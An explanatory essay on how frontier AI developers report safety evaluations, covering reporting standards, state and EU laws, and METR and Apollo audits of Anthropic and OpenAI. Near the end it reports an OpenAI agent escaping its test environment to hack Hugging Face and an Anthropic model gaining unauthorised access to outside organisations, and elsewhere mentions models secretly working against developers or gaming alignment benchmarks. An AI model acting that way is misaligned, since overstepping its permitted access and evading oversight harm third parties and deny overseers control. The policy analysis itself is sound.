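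Reuel and colleagues address selective reporting directly in two questions on their checklist. One is "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" The other requires evaluators to explain how they deal with the "file drawer" risk, that researchers will hold back results they would rather not publish. The answers can't go on the researchers' website, which collects only published information. They deliberately limited it this way because people have rarely filled in long forms that duplicate work they have already done for a system card. This makes the website easier to maintain, but a developer can ignore the two questions that would reveal the most.

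A short form can still make gaps obvious. Dhar and colleagues filled in an EvalCard for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using its published documentation. The card lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but only "N.A." under safety evaluations and outside risk assessments. A reader can immediately see that something is missing, which is much of what supporters hope for. But the reader can't tell from "N.A." whether Alibaba ran no safety tests on this version or ran them and didn't publish the results.

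### How real reports compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, but two of them graded most benchmarks independently before the group settled any differences, and they sent the grades to the companies for comment.

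The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 applicable criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report. None met the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance) or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

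The missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The models had to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed advice SecureBio had not yet published, and it did state which format it used. But it did not explain how the format might affect the result, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

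Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts took a harder version. Even so, a model that matches or beats experts is much more alarming than one that is somewhat better than the last Gemini, which is all that Google's report showed.

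Reporting is less complete outside these flagship reports. Reuel and colleagues grouped results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of these omissions may come from the collection software, which may miss settings that a developer published in a separate document. Scores also differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. One model, QwQ-32B, scored 12% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, according to one source and 76% according to another. A gap that large almost certainly comes from the test conditions or the scoring.

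Outside testers also leave information out of their reports. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they described the circumstances of the testing. The average was 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 2. Reports were fairly good on what the testers examined (1.25) and how (1.15), but poor on access and resources (0.35) and worst on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). The seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute) averaged about 1.0, compared with about 0.8 for the 13 by developers, but all seven scored 0 on how the testers were chosen and paid. Outside reviewers who hold developers to a standard form should probably fill one in themselves.

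The broadest scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities grade companies on 100 indicators, from training data to how people use a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website gives the 2025 average as 41, four points above the average in the first edition in 2023 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

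The fall looks worse than it was because the researchers had made several indicators harder and added four companies, two of which (xAI and Midjourney) tied for the lowest score, 14. But the new companies don't explain all of it, because seven of the nine companies graded in both years also scored lower. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. IBM rose to 95 under the harder rules, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Companies have also become less willing to take part, with 74% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

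Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and that there is little sign of an industry-wide incentive. Unravelling would be such an incentive, and its absence is the best argument for making reports compulsory.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Chae and colleagues point out that this threshold excludes most of the models that people download and adapt. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises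 their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only the basic facts.

A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. By Dye's reasoning, this rule is good because readers at least learn that the developer is withholding something. But they do not learn about a test that the developer never mentioned, since leaving it out requires no redaction.

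California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law does not make clear what would count as breaking a framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same $500 million revenue threshold. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also permits redactions. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require an independent audit, but New York and California do not.

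These laws fall well short of the standard report that supporters want. They concern catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or environmental impact, the subjects that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found missing from most releases. They do not prescribe a common format or require a list of all tests. California's risk summaries cover the assessments that a developer makes under its own framework, so if the framework is vague, it is unclear what the developer must report.

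Many frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. For important decisions, such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could avoid much of this vagueness, even if criteria from the nuclear industry are too strict for a field this young. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 should help, because it now requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

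The fines may be too small to matter. For any company above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer might rationally break that law if an honest answer would expose it to a bigger copyright or privacy claim. A company could likewise decide to break SB 53 if a bad safety result would cost it more in lost sales than the fine. However, fines can add up over several violations, and a prosecution would bring publicity that a large company would want to avoid.

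### A complete form can still mislead

The main objection is that a developer can complete every field and still deceive its readers. It might choose a test that misses the real danger, put little effort into elicitation so that a dangerous model looks harmless, or make up the numbers. McCaslin and colleagues accept part of this. They designed STREAM to assess reporting alone, and they warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are "highly flawed". They also recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars, so the figures that regulators required were wrong.

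Supporters reply that a flattering report is easier to see through when it has to be specific. If a developer must state how many hours it spent on elicitation, an expert can judge whether that was enough. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers. Instead of asking how a test was developed, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answer key. They also want developers to specify in advance which results would change their conclusions, and to register this publicly or with a credible third party, so that developers can't change the threshold after seeing the scores.

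A false answer is also easier for a prosecutor to disprove if it is specific. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. "We take biological risks seriously" is almost impossible to prove false, but several employees will know whether "We ran this benchmark ten times without safeguards, and the average score was 47%" is true. The same law protects some of those employees if they report a serious danger or a violation.

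This is a good reply to the objection that developers will flatter themselves, but a weaker one to the objection that they will lie. Outside experts can criticise a method that a developer describes, and they can sometimes repeat a test on the released model. They can't confirm that the developer ran a private test on an unreleased version, and a prosecutor may never hear about the lie unless an employee comes forward. STREAM already relies on an outsider to vouch for material too dangerous to publish, so standard reports do involve developers sharing some secrets with outsiders.

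The list of all tests has the same weakness. The developer writes the list, and it would restart unravelling only if customers trusted it to be complete. If a developer can safely leave a test off, customers again cannot tell whether the developer has a result to hide, as Dye described.

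## The case for independent auditors with inside access

An outsider could check a developer's list of tests against its internal records. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do this kind of work. The auditors would read confidential documents, question staff and examine unreleased systems, then publish a conclusion that customers, insurers and politicians could rely on without seeing the evidence.

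AI developers have good reasons to keep some of the important evidence private, and most outsiders could not interpret it anyway. Companies in other industries already share secrets, under tightly controlled terms, with financial auditors, prospective buyers and experts they pay to try to break into their networks. Letting companies check their own work instead has a poor record in many of those industries.

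Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that seemed too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and pass on only a summary. The company could correct factual errors in the draft report but not influence its conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a shortened or redacted version.

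Six of the 48 people listed on the proposal worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which have since agreed to carry out assessments inside OpenAI. These six know the work well, but their employers stand to gain if auditing spreads.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent a week reading documents the company picked should sound less certain than one who spent months searching its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer says it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons ten times without safeguards and got an average score of 47%.

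At AAL-1, the auditor gets some non-public information but depends heavily on what the company provides. It might read the test report, rerun the test and confirm that the model scores about 47%, but it would have to take the company's word that nobody had run a more worrying test. Conclusions at this level are mainly about one system.

An AAL-2 auditor sees more internal material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. It might read the original test logs, ask the engineers what else they tried and find out whether managers acted on the results. It could then comment on how the company handles dangerous findings in general.

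An AAL-3 auditor would rely on even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. It might search the company's computing records for tests the company had not mentioned. A determined company might still be able to hide something important. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out serious deception and so confirm that the company had reported every test that mattered.

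In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they want companies and governments to fund research and early trials.

For now, even a good audit cannot rule out that the company hid something serious. This is a weakness if the auditor's job is to show that a list of tests is complete. Still, an audit makes hiding a result harder, because employees would have to keep their accounts consistent with one another and with the records.

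An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state what each conclusion assumes, and to withdraw it automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. Under their proposal, major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

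A model can pass every test and still cause harm if someone steals it or if managers ignore a warning from their own staff. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole. They want audits to cover a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its AI systems.

A developer's own employees often use a model long before anyone else can, and some models are never released. If outsiders test only what a company is about to release, they may miss its most capable system. A company could also pass a review of its product while giving an unreleased model broad freedom on its internal network.

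A whole-company audit takes much longer than a test of one model, and the auditor needs to understand security and management as well as AI. The auditor also has to see far more of what the company would rather keep private, so the terms of access become very important.

### What METR could publish in early 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest public example of such work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

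Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions badly framed and the answer options too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work.

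METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests since the model's release had suggested that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic then planned to revise the report, so METR also wrote an updated review. It published both reviews and recommended the original to readers, who can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made any corrections.

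METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and asked which non-public details it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response.

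The companies had other ways to influence what the public learned. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing something it disliked. The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

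METR explains its compromises more openly than most organisations do. It needs good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which one handled its models worst. METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

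### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

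Anthropic's explanation resembles the argument by Brundage and colleagues. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where examiners work inside the institutions they oversee. But bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

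METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic has a contractual right to redact non-public information from the published report. The redactions must fall within categories the two sides defined in advance, though EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether a particular passage belongs in one.

These terms are better than METR's older ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, describes an engagement in which Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led to small wording changes and some improvements in method but did not change their conclusions. Still, readers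 can have more confidence in a critical review when the company had no power to stop it.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

On 5 November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

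Anthropic let METR see training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, how much computing power went to different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer, so METR depended on Anthropic's records and staff for its main evidence. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, METR's review looks closer to AAL-2 than earlier reviews did, but METR could not have ruled out a serious deception.

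METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

| METR's calculation or judgement | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
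|---|---|
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data with different assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR included and how it assumed the difficulty of tasks was distributed. Most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's scores for its earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

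Inside access improved METR's evidence about Anthropic's pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make this hard to believe. METR could also date each of those models from when most Anthropic employees could first use it.

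METR also helped to interpret staff impressions. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computing power, or may run many experiments that lead nowhere.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

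Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

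Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a good reason to hide a training method, because knowing it could speed up the whole industry, which is the danger METR was investigating. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing material would have helped anyone.

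METR also disclosed that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and improving safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Readers at least know that the check was planned and never finished, but the episode shows how much of a review's scope a developer can still control.

One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

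### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic had already addressed the same question in its August risk report. In the public version, it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

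METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it made an uncertain estimate very close to two look like a clear "no". Only Anthropic and its reviewers had both versions and could see the difference.

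The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the policy's test for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress qualifies only if Anthropic observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

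METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, went further and interpreted the October findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the test for dramatic acceleration. In its filing for a share listing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that test.

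Cotra may well be right, but METR's estimate does not prove it. METR measured progress against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace in an earlier period. METR itself listed an unusually slow baseline as one reason the true acceleration might be lower than its estimate. Even if the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly due to AI".

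A company whose estimate is 1.97 can therefore defend several answers about whether it has crossed a threshold of 2. Without METR, the public would have had only the answer Anthropic chose.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose well, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

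OpenAI says it gives each assessor access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. METR will examine misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches, but only within the selected run and the agreed limits on access.

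That access is valuable, but it is hardly the access of an employee, who can usually follow a problem from one project to the next. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under September's White House accord on AI safety and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the pilot is only the first phase, but it would need to say when wider access will follow.

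Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will assess four claims by OpenAI, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, with a list of the questions it could not answer.

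Apollo's publication terms are better than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Another of Apollo's terms, which may cause more trouble, bars it from publishing information it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule could prevent Apollo from printing an employee's mistake as fact, but it could also keep out an accurate account of something that left no written record, such as a conversation in which a manager told a team to stop testing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which makes it harder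 for OpenAI to hide that it is withholding information.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but an auditor has to be accountable to someone other than the company paying for the improvements.

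### How far to trust the auditors

Six weeks before METR published its findings, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the enthusiasm for auditing was premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned in training to game it. Cotra saw a useful role for auditors, but argued that nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden and everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

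This is a strong objection to auditing AI the way accountants audit a company's books. Accountants have detailed, widely accepted rules for deciding what counts as revenue. METR had to decide how to measure the speed of AI progress, and its team was not unanimous about the result. If outside researchers could see the redacted data, they could try other methods and perhaps find a mistake.

Supporters of auditing can reply that publishing everything was never an option. If METR had refused to let Anthropic redact its reviews, the public would probably have had only Anthropic's August wording. METR's reviews have also been more critical than one might expect from an organisation that depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR rejected the evidence in one risk report, questioned the wording of another and told readers how much Anthropic had removed from METR's own report.

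METR accepts that its readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The clearest example is its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Cotra uses this finding to argue that superintelligence could arrive much sooner than most outside researchers expect, while pointing out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. Readers who trust METR have good reason to worry, while others can examine the public benchmark analysis, though it is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

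Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a regulator could sometimes read the unredacted report and check whether the public version was fair. METR cannot arrange that on its own, because Anthropic controls the confidential evidence. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

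## The case for public authorities that can compel testing

When Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing budget, METR could do little more than tell readers about it. Supporters of public inspection doubt that better contracts would fix this. If a developer can refuse a reviewer, choose the dates or end the work early, the reviewer can hold it to a standard only while the developer agrees. These supporters want a public authority with the legal power to demand documents, test models and, in the worst cases, block a release.

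A voluntary system also misses the companies that don't volunteer, which may be the ones that most need inspecting. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

Inspectors with legal powers, such as tax inspectors, can also be blunter because, unlike METR, they don't depend on a company inviting them back.

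### What EU law requires of developers

The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Most of them must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the regulator on request.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

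The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model's risks around the time of release. They must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in such a young field, but a developer that offers unattractive terms may have trouble finding anyone. Developers also choose their own evaluators.

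### How much access is "appropriate"?

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. The Code says only that appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They suggest a level of access for each phrase.

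| Level and matching phrase | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | They can send prompts and read the answers, with minimal background information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | They can also see some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
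| AL3, "more innovative" | They can examine all of the internal workings and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A leap in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Evaluators who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability that would appear if they retrained the model or examined its internal activity. But deeper access is risky for companies, because some internal data can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who visits several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

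The levels are the researchers' own interpretation, and the AI Office does not have to adopt them. Until the Office or a court settles how much access the Code requires, the legal duty is too vague to produce consistent standards by itself. One developer could give its evaluators a few days to prompt the model while another gave them full access to it, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

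### What the AI Office can do and has done

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the articles that grant these powers. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to give them access (Article 92). It can also order the company to fix a problem or withdraw the model (Article 93), and it can impose fines (Article 101).

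*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Office can also fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, which makes some selective disclosure illegal. A developer that ran ten tests and reported only one would be breaking the law if the Office had asked for all of them. But the Office has to request the information first, and it may not know what to ask for. The Act also doesn't make developers wait for approval before they release a model.

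Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The request was called a "Simple request for information", though he found it less simple than its title suggested, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the first use of the powers but did not name the companies.

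Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the EU AI Office had questioned the two companies. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and demanded more. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

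METR could never have made such a demand. However, the publicly known enforcement consists of requests for information, and outsiders cannot judge how good the answers were. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest its reach. The Act regulates models on the European market, and a model still in a laboratory's test environment may not be on any market. If the narrower reading prevails, the Office's powers will be weakest while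 only the developer knows what its model can do.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies too, but they test unreleased models only if the developers agree. A developer can decline, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Even when a developer agrees to testing, it decides how long the testers have. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, based on its first year of work, describes three tiers of testing. The lightest tier, automated tests, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The institute warns that these tests have low accuracy and may miss a model's most advanced abilities. A standard test takes one to two weeks, and a thorough one, in which experts try to break the safeguards,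 can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the institute's own estimates, that was too short even for the lightest tier with quality checks and a report.

The institute's publications have varied a lot in how much they reveal. In May 2024 it published test results that identified the models only by colour, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had done worst. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports that named the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Often, though, the public gets only a summary in the developer's system card. In September 2025 CAISI disclosed much more about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishing a long and mostly unfavourable evaluation. It could download and test those models without anyone's permission.

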